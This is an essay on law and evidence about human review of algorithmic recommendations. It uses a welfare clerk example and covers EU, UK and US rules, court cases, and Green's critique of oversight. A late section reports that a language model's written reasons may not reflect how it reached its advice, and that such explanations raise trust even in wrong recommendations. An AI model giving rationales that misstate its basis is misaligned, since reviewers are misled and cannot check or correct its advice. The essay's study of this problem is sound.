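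The European Commission has tried to loosen Article 22. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would have turned the prohibition into a list of situations in which organisations may automate decisions. The change would have let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could make it instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions.

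Member states seem to have been unconvinced by the proposed change to Article 22. They received the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the change appeared to be gone from the draft compromise. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the separate AI part of the package moved faster and reached a provisional agreement in May. Rijo's explainer from October still treats the original Article 22 as the law. The Commission's proposal would not have addressed the clerk's case anyway, because it changed when an organisation may automate a decision but kept the word "solely".

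### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has replaced Article 22 with new articles, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under them, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

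The Act makes a token click less useful as a defence, but it also loosens the restrictions on automated decisions. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them respond, obtain human review and contest the result. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data. A welfare office whose clerk hastily approves the software's recommendations could therefore often stay within the law by admitting that the software decides and providing these safeguards. If the software used medical records, the office would also need explicit consent or a legal basis tied to a substantial public interest.

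Guidance on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement is still unsettled. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft from 31 March, the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome. The review should happen before the decision takes effect and for every person, so checking a sample of files is not enough. Designing the software doesn't count as involvement. The ICO gives the example of an HR manager who reviews an employee's clocking-in data before issuing a warning for lateness. His decision has meaningful human involvement, even though an automated flag prompted it.

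The consultation on the draft closed in May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* forecast final guidance during the summer and a statutory code no earlier than 2027. Courts would have to take the statutory code into account. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming in November.

Under the draft, the careful clerk's decisions count as human and 99 of the hasty clerk's count as automated. The ICO also wants organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. If the welfare office followed this advice, the careful clerk would have to record something about the 99 recommendations she accepted as well as the one she refused, which would reduce the justification asymmetry. Some asymmetry would remain if an acceptance needed only "reviewed, agree" and a refusal still needed a paragraph.

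Older guidance gave more attention to the consequences of refusing a recommendation. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) quotes the regulator's view that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for an override. The regulator also warned that if reviewers routinely agree and can't show that they genuinely assessed the output, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. This is probably the best official answer to the high acceptance rate. The 99 acceptances don't by themselves prove that the decisions were solely automated, but the office would need to explain them.

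Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO found employers often described recruitment tools as decision support when there was little meaningful human involvement. Employers have a reason to prefer that description. Under the new articles, the right to contest a decision disappears once a human is meaningfully involved, so a candidate can't use it if a manager carefully considered the rejection. The ICO accepts that employers may choose either to involve a human meaningfully or to provide the safeguards. The complaint about the Home Office's immigration software raises the same question of whether a caseworker's click counts as meaningful involvement.

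Two features of the Act could weaken the test. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that a described arrangement does or does not involve a human meaningfully, so they could in principle declare that the hasty clerk's click is enough. The intelligence services also have a much looser rule, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. Both clerks had that opportunity 100 times, so none of their decisions would count as entirely automated, even if the hasty clerk had never opened a file.

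### Loomis and the reasons for following a score

The best-known American case on algorithmic advice is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A report from COMPAS, the tool that New York's parole board also uses, rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when he sentenced Loomis to prison. Loomis argued that this denied him due process, partly because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret.

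The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of scores. A judge may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor. The judge must also explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain scores must carry written warnings, including that COMPAS predicts the behaviour of groups and that some studies have questioned how it classifies minority offenders.

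Loomis is unusual because it requires a judge who follows the score to give reasons. If the same rule applied to the welfare office, the clerk's acceptance rate would not matter. For each claim she held, the office would need to show that something besides the software supported the hold. The careful clerk could probably do this, although her clicks left no record of her reasons, while the hasty clerk would have to go back to the files to find some.

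The main weakness of the Loomis decision is that it relies on a statement nobody can check. The judge who sentenced Loomis later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. A judge may sincerely believe such a statement even if the score influenced him. An official who has already accepted a recommendation can usually find a supporting fact, since most files contain some facts on each side.

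### California, Colorado and the "key factor"

California's privacy regulator has written rules for technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. According to Rijo, the duties apply from 1 January 2027. They bind businesses, not government agencies, so suppose the clerk now processes loan applications for a large lender in Los Angeles.

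The rules define "substantially" narrowly, as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The careful clerk meets this standard. Because the hasty clerk does not, the lender would have to notify that clerk's applicants in advance, explain the technology on request and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a person.

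The definition refers to the clerk's authority but not to how hard it is for her to use it. A lender could give its staff full authority to refuse recommendations, demand a page of explanation for each refusal, and still claim that humans decide. Rouvroy described this situation, and California's test would not detect it as long as the clerk read the files.

An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. The regulator removed this after businesses objected. Australia has since adopted a similar idea, but only as a disclosure requirement. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) explains that from 10 December 2026 organisations must disclose in their privacy policies certain programs that make or inform significant decisions, including those that are a key factor in a human's decision.

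Colorado's 2024 law on artificial intelligence was broader still. As first passed, it covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and essential government services. An AI system's output was a substantial factor if it helped in making the decision and could change the outcome.

| Rule | When it covers a decision that a person signs | Careful clerk | Hasty clerk |
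|---|---|---|---|
| California's final rules | The person lacks knowledge, authority or a real review | Not covered | Covered |
| California's earlier draft | The output is a key factor | Probably covered | Covered |
| Australia's disclosure rule | The program is substantially and directly related to the decision | Probably covered | Covered |
| Colorado's 2024 law, as passed | The output assists and could alter the outcome | Covered | Covered |

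Calling an output a recommendation would not exempt it under Colorado's original test, because a recommendation almost by definition assists a decision and could alter the outcome. But the law attached substantial duties to this broad definition, including impact assessments and a chance to appeal, and it met heavy resistance. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026 and continued to debate a replacement. The 2024 wording is therefore a good example of a test that applies whatever the output is called, but it is not a reliable guide to what Colorado employers now owe applicants.

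### When advice has legal effect

American courts had long before faced a similar problem with sentencing guidelines calculated by hand. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), a jury had convicted Freddie Booker of a drug offence for which the federal guidelines allowed at most 21 years and 10 months. The judge then found that he had sold far more of the drug and had obstructed justice, which raised the range, and sentenced him to 30 years. The Supreme Court held that mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they made a longer sentence depend on facts that no jury had found. As a remedy, it made the guidelines advisory.

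Judges still had to calculate the recommended range and consider it. Federal law also requires specific written reasons for a sentence outside the range, while a sentence inside it usually needs only a shorter explanation. Appeal courts may presume that a sentence inside the range is reasonable. The statute therefore creates a justification asymmetry, and the courts reinforce it. But in *Gall v. United States* (2007) the Supreme Court rejected a rigid formula that required stronger reasons in proportion to the percentage by which a judge departed from the range, so judges can justify a departure with reasons that aren't numerical.

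In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court considered whether such advice had legal force. Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud in 1999 and 2000, when the guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison. By the time of his sentencing, they recommended 70 to 87 months, and the judge gave him 70. The Constitution forbids increasing the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. The government argued that the new guidelines had not increased Peugh's punishment, because the judge had been free to ignore them.

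The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, holding that the change created a significant risk of a longer sentence. The majority relied partly on the rules that steered judges towards the range and partly on statistics showing that, since 2007, judges had gone outside the range without a government request in less than a fifth of cases. The dissenters replied that advisory guidelines influence judges only by persuading them. Albright later tried to measure this distinction between information and pressure in Kentucky, but neither side in the case had an experiment like hers.

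Of these tests, Peugh's is closest to Rouvroy's view, because the Court recognised that advice a judge may lawfully refuse can still change what happens to a defendant. Like Colorado's original test, it applies whether the clerk is careful or hasty. Suppose the welfare office lowers its threshold from 50% to 20%, so that claims E to H change from "pay" to "hold". If a clerk follows 19 of every 20 recommendations to hold, most of those claimants will wait longer for their money, even if she reads their files carefully and is free to pay them.

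A benefits claimant could not rely on *Peugh*, because the constitutional rule it applied concerns punishment. In *Beckles v. United States* (2017), the Supreme Court also declined to extend *Peugh*'s reasoning to claims that the advisory guidelines are too vague, because the guidelines only guide a judge's discretion. *Peugh* still supports Hausman's argument about ICE that when an agency changes its software's recommendations, it changes its policy and should say so openly.

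## Whether human review can be made effective

Even if a court treats the welfare office's recommendation as a decision, the claimant still needs someone able and willing to change it. People who agree that advice can be binding disagree about whether the official reviewing the recommendation can be that person. Some want to make it easier for her to reject a recommendation. Green thinks governments should stop relying on officials like her to catch an algorithm's mistakes. European lawmakers have mostly taken the first approach, though their two main laws try to fix different problems.

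### What the AI Act gives a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a text consolidated to July 2026, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables reviewers to do several things, including:

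- understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice when something goes wrong
- "remain aware" of automation bias, especially where the system makes recommendations to people
- decide "in any particular situation" to disregard, override or reverse its output.

The official therefore has to be able to refuse, but Article 14 does not limit how hard it may be for her to do so. A vendor could sell the welfare office software with a "reject" button that opens a page-long form, and argue that it had complied. Awareness of automation bias would not help an official who already distrusts the recommendation, like the Polish clerks who left profiles unchanged.

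Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the office using the system decides how many files each official gets. The Act does require the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and "support" could include enough time. The Commission may clarify this, because the 2026 amendments published on EUR-Lex provide for guidelines on deployers' duties as well as on Article 14. Under the same amendments, organisations must support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

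Article 14 is much stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This reverses the usual asymmetry between accepting and rejecting a recommendation, since one doubtful reviewer is enough to block a match. If two reviewers judged independently and each confirmed 30% of false matches, only 9% would get past both. But lawmakers may waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, and a false match can do great harm in those fields.

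None of these oversight duties applies to the welfare office yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the category that includes benefits software.

### Protection for people who override

The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closer to Rouvroy's concern because it deals with what may happen to people after they review a decision. It covers companies that organise work through apps, such as Uber and Deliveroo. Article 10 requires these companies to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions and to give them the authority to override those decisions. They must also have "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions.

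Suppose a reviewer at a delivery company refuses to suspend ten couriers whom the software has flagged for fraud, and one of them turns out to have cheated. Under this rule, her manager could not punish her for overriding the software, but he could still claim that he dismissed her for poor judgment in general, and a court would have to decide whether to believe him. A target like the one alleged at naviHealth, backed by the threat of dismissal, would be very hard to defend.

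The protection may not reach everyone who needs it. It covers people whose function is "oversight and evaluation". The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend a worker or close their account, but it doesn't require that person to be one of the protected reviewers. Nor does it repeat the protection for the contact person whom companies must provide to explain decisions to workers. A company might therefore protect a small team that writes evaluations while unprotected clerks handle the suspensions, though courts could read the article more broadly.

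Article 11 offers a less obvious remedy by requiring a company to give a worker written reasons when it suspends him or refuses to pay him and software took or supported the decision. He must receive them by the day the decision takes effect. Accepting a harsh recommendation, such as suspending a courier, therefore takes more justification than rejecting it, because the company owes no reasons if the reviewer rejects it. This is close to what Rouvroy proposed in 2016, except that under Article 11 the courier doesn't have to ask.

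A directive obliges governments to change their own law, and employees generally can't enforce one against a private company until they do. Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (2026) reported that all but four member states had missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. 444's Hungarian report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) listed the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and said that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) had counted eight governments, including Germany's, that had not published a draft. It is therefore too early to know whether the protection makes reviewers more willing to override recommendations.

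### Matching the remedy to the cost

An office could do a good deal without waiting for a law. But the proposed remedies address different problems, so an office that picks the wrong one may change very little.

| Remedy | What it addresses | Closest evidence | What it costs the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a judgment before seeing the advice | The pull of the advice on the official's own view | Experiments in which this improved decisions | A full review of each file |
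| Require reasons for accepting as well as refusing | The extra paperwork of refusing | The antibiotic trial, which required reasons only for departures | Time on every acceptance, and boilerplate |
| Audit acceptances | Blame that falls mainly on refusals | Studies showing that judges respond to scrutiny | Auditors' time |
| Protect time for review | Lost output | Polish clerks' short interviews | Fewer files per official |
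| Drop compliance targets | A limit that good reasons can't lift | Virginia officers' ways around their limit | Bad overrides may also increase |

The first remedy is the best tested. Green cites experiments, including his own with Yiling Chen, in which people worked better with an algorithm if they made a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. A dated record of the official's first view would also help her show an auditor that she had doubts from the start. But the office may have bought the software to save time. If a proper review takes ten minutes and accepting a recommendation takes two, 100 files take almost 17 hours instead of just over three. Requiring this review for only a random fifth of the files would take less time. The office could also choose claims close to the threshold, but the official would soon learn that being asked for her view meant the case was close.

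Recording a judgment before seeing the recommendation does not make it less risky to refuse. An official could write "pay", see "hold", and hold the money because she fears the consequences of refusing, though the office would at least know that she had changed her decision.

Requiring reasons for acceptances can reduce a justification asymmetry, but it can also add a lot of work. Suppose an official accepts 95 recommendations a week at two minutes each and refuses five at twenty minutes each, which takes 290 minutes. If each acceptance also requires three minutes of writing, her weekly total rises to 575 minutes, while the extra time for a refusal only falls from 18 minutes to 15. If the office instead accepted two-line reasons for refusals, and each refusal then took eight minutes, the extra time would fall to six minutes and the total to 230. Claimants whose money she holds back may still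 deserve reasons, but the office should not expect writing them to make her much freer to refuse recommendations, and it would do better to require reasons for acceptances only when it holds back money.

Audits address blame. In the earlier example based on McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a needless delay cost 1 and a wrong payment cost 4, and an official who made a wrong payment against the advice suffered an extra loss of 5. This cut the risk at which she would pay from 20% to 10%. An audit that also made her answer for needlessly holding claims on the software's advice could restore the original threshold. The extra loss from a needless hold would have to be 1.25, because

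$$\frac{1 + 1.25}{(1 + 1.25) + (4 + 5)} = 20\%$$

If auditors caught only one needless hold in ten, the official's penalty for each one caught would have to be 12.5, so an occasional, friendly audit would not offset a frightening inquiry into a wrong payment. Reducing the penalty of 5 for a wrong payment would be kinder and probably wiser. Punishing both kinds of mistake could make officials pass every difficult file to a supervisor.

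An audit also has to be large enough to find mistakes. If one acceptance in 20 is a careless mistake, auditors need to check about 60 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Nobody can tell whether a detained defendant needed to be detained, so in those cases auditors would have to ask whether the judge considered the right facts, not whether she was correct.

Setting aside time for review works only if the amount doesn't depend on what the official decides. If an office credited staff with ten files whenever they refused a recommendation, it would be rewarding refusals. It could instead allow a fixed time per file. Dropping compliance targets costs almost nothing by comparison, but it gives more freedom to officials with poor judgment as well as those with good judgment, and most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm. Where the office can find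 out how cases turned out, giving officials that feedback would be a better control than limiting refusals.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green doubts that repairs like these will be enough. Policies that call for meaningful oversight usually require that reviewers be able to override the tool, understand it, and weigh everything relevant instead of relying on its output. He finds little evidence that any of this improves decisions. Most reviewers in high-stakes settings can already override the tool, and they tend to do it badly. In the experiments he cites, explanations did not help people make better use of predictions. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

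Risk scores also affect people who try to weigh every consideration. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a score. An official might consider the claimant's eviction carefully and still give it less weight than she would have without the software.

An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find the predictions that are wrong. Green argues that finding these errors is harder than making the predictions.

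Green's political objection is that human oversight makes bad tools look acceptable. If legislators believe that a reviewer will catch the errors, they look less closely at the tool, and when it fails they can blame the reviewer. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The system's producers and the police chief blamed the investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If that figure applied to individual matches, detectives would have had to reject 24 of every 25. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective, because they chose to use the system.

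Rouvroy expected an official who follows the system to be able to shift the blame onto it, but in the Detroit case the blame shifted from the system to the official. A reviewer who hears about both kinds of case may conclude that no choice is safe.

Green finds a similar problem in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court allowed judges to use risk scores partly because the score hadn't changed the sentence. He argues that courts have no reason to use scores that never change a decision, since scores can improve decisions only by changing some of them.

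### Making the institution justify the tool

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first check whether society should ban the use outright, as some cities have done with police use of facial recognition. If not, the proper role for the algorithm would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
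|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

The welfare office's decision needs a fair amount of discretion, because a delay harms some claimants much more than others. Even with a sound algorithm, Green would have officials decide alone unless experiments showed that they decided better with the software. He would first test members of the public, who are quick and cheap to study, and then officials in a laboratory. For routine decisions and a trustworthy tool, he would accept little human involvement, since too much could make decisions worse.

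The public, or a body accountable to it, would then have to approve the agency's written case. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. The departments' reports are public, and the council discusses them in an open meeting.

Defenders of human review can answer that Green moves too quickly from what reviewers have done to what they could do. Sztandar-Sztanderska's work on Polish job centres suggests that a clerk is limited by her circumstances as well as by her judgment. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) drew on eight months in a child welfare agency in the American Midwest and reached the compatible conclusion that algorithms could support caseworkers' discretion when the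 agency's own procedures backed them up. Green partly concedes the point by calling the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question. But freeing a reviewer to act on her judgment helps only if her judgment is good, and neither study measured whether it was.

The laboratory tests that Green proposes could miss the pressures that Rouvroy describes, because participants don't expect an audit or fear for their jobs. Officials who override an algorithm sensibly in an experiment might still obey it at work. Green would have agencies keep monitoring a tool after they adopt it, which could reveal the problem, but only after the tool had affected real claimants.

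Initial approval can also go out of date. ICE had been using its software for years when it removed the option to recommend release. To catch a change like that, an agency would need new approval whenever it altered a threshold or the list of possible recommendations. Public review can have an effect, as when testimony led Pennsylvania's commission to weaken its sentencing tool. But a busy council may also approve a long report that few members have read, in which case the council's supervision would be nominal too.

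Meehl's followers would object that Green puts the burden of proof on only one side. An agency must show that an algorithm helps, but its officials can keep making decisions without one and never have to show that they decide well. If their decisions are inconsistent or biased, those decisions also harm people while the review goes on.

Institutional oversight and individual review are better at different things. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that individual reviewers are poorly placed to stop a discriminatory algorithm, and no reviewer can make an unjust use of a tool just, so institutions should address both problems. But a council that approves the hotline's tool will never meet the family whose records contain a mistake, and a reviewer working on that family's case is better placed to catch it.

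### When the advice comes with an argument

An official who sees only a score has no reasons to assess. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can write a page of reasons for holding claim F, but it is unclear whether having them makes her freer to reject the recommendation.

Specific reasons should help human review in one respect, because they give the official a claim she can check and refute. Suppose the model writes that the claimant's payslip shows £900 while his bank statement shows £1,400. The official can open both documents. If the extra £500 is a loan from his brother, she can reject the recommendation in one sentence, without having to dispute an unexplained 28% probability.

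But the model can produce reasons much faster than she can check them. Checking six reasons at four minutes each would take her 24 minutes before she wrote a word of her own. Anyone who reviewed the file later would see the model's polished page next to her two lines. Rouvroy thought an official would need arguments as quantifiable as the algorithm's. With a language model, she might need arguments as long and fluent as the model's.

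In several studies that Green cites, explanations led people to trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. In one, by Lai and Tan, this happened with explanations that had no basis in how the algorithm worked. The studies predate today's chatbots, but a language model's written reasons also may not describe how it arrived at its advice, so an official could refute all of them without addressing what produced the recommendation.

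In the 2026 experiments on chatbots and skill, people who asked the AI for hints or took a position first did better once the AI was gone than people who simply took its answer. But performance without the AI is only indirect evidence of whether a reviewer would catch a bad recommendation or dare to refuse it.

Language models also weaken one of the design remedies. If an office requires officials to explain why they accepted a recommendation, they can paste in the model's paragraph, and the file will look more carefully reviewed than it was. The same applies to the written reasons that the Platform Work Directive guarantees to couriers. A judgment that officials must record before they see the advice would be harder to fake this way, provided they have no access to the model at that stage.

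The software could also help her disagree. She could tell it about the brother's loan and ask it to draft the case for paying, which might cut the time a refusal takes from twenty minutes to five. An office could also have the model set out the best case on each side before it shows any recommendation, so that an official who disagrees already has a written argument to work from. This would help an official who lacks time or confidence in her writing. It would help less if her manager counts refusals, and it could make a poor override look as well reasoned as a good one.

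An office could test this on old files whose correct outcome it knows, including some for which the model's recommendation is wrong. Some officials would see only "hold" or "pay", some would also see the model's reasons, and others would see the arguments for both holding and paying. Each official would privately estimate the risk before and after seeing the advice, then sign a decision that her real supervisor would read. If the reasons changed her private estimate, they persuaded her, rightly or wrongly. If her estimate still favoured paying but she signed "hold", the reasons had made it harder for her to refuse the recommendation.
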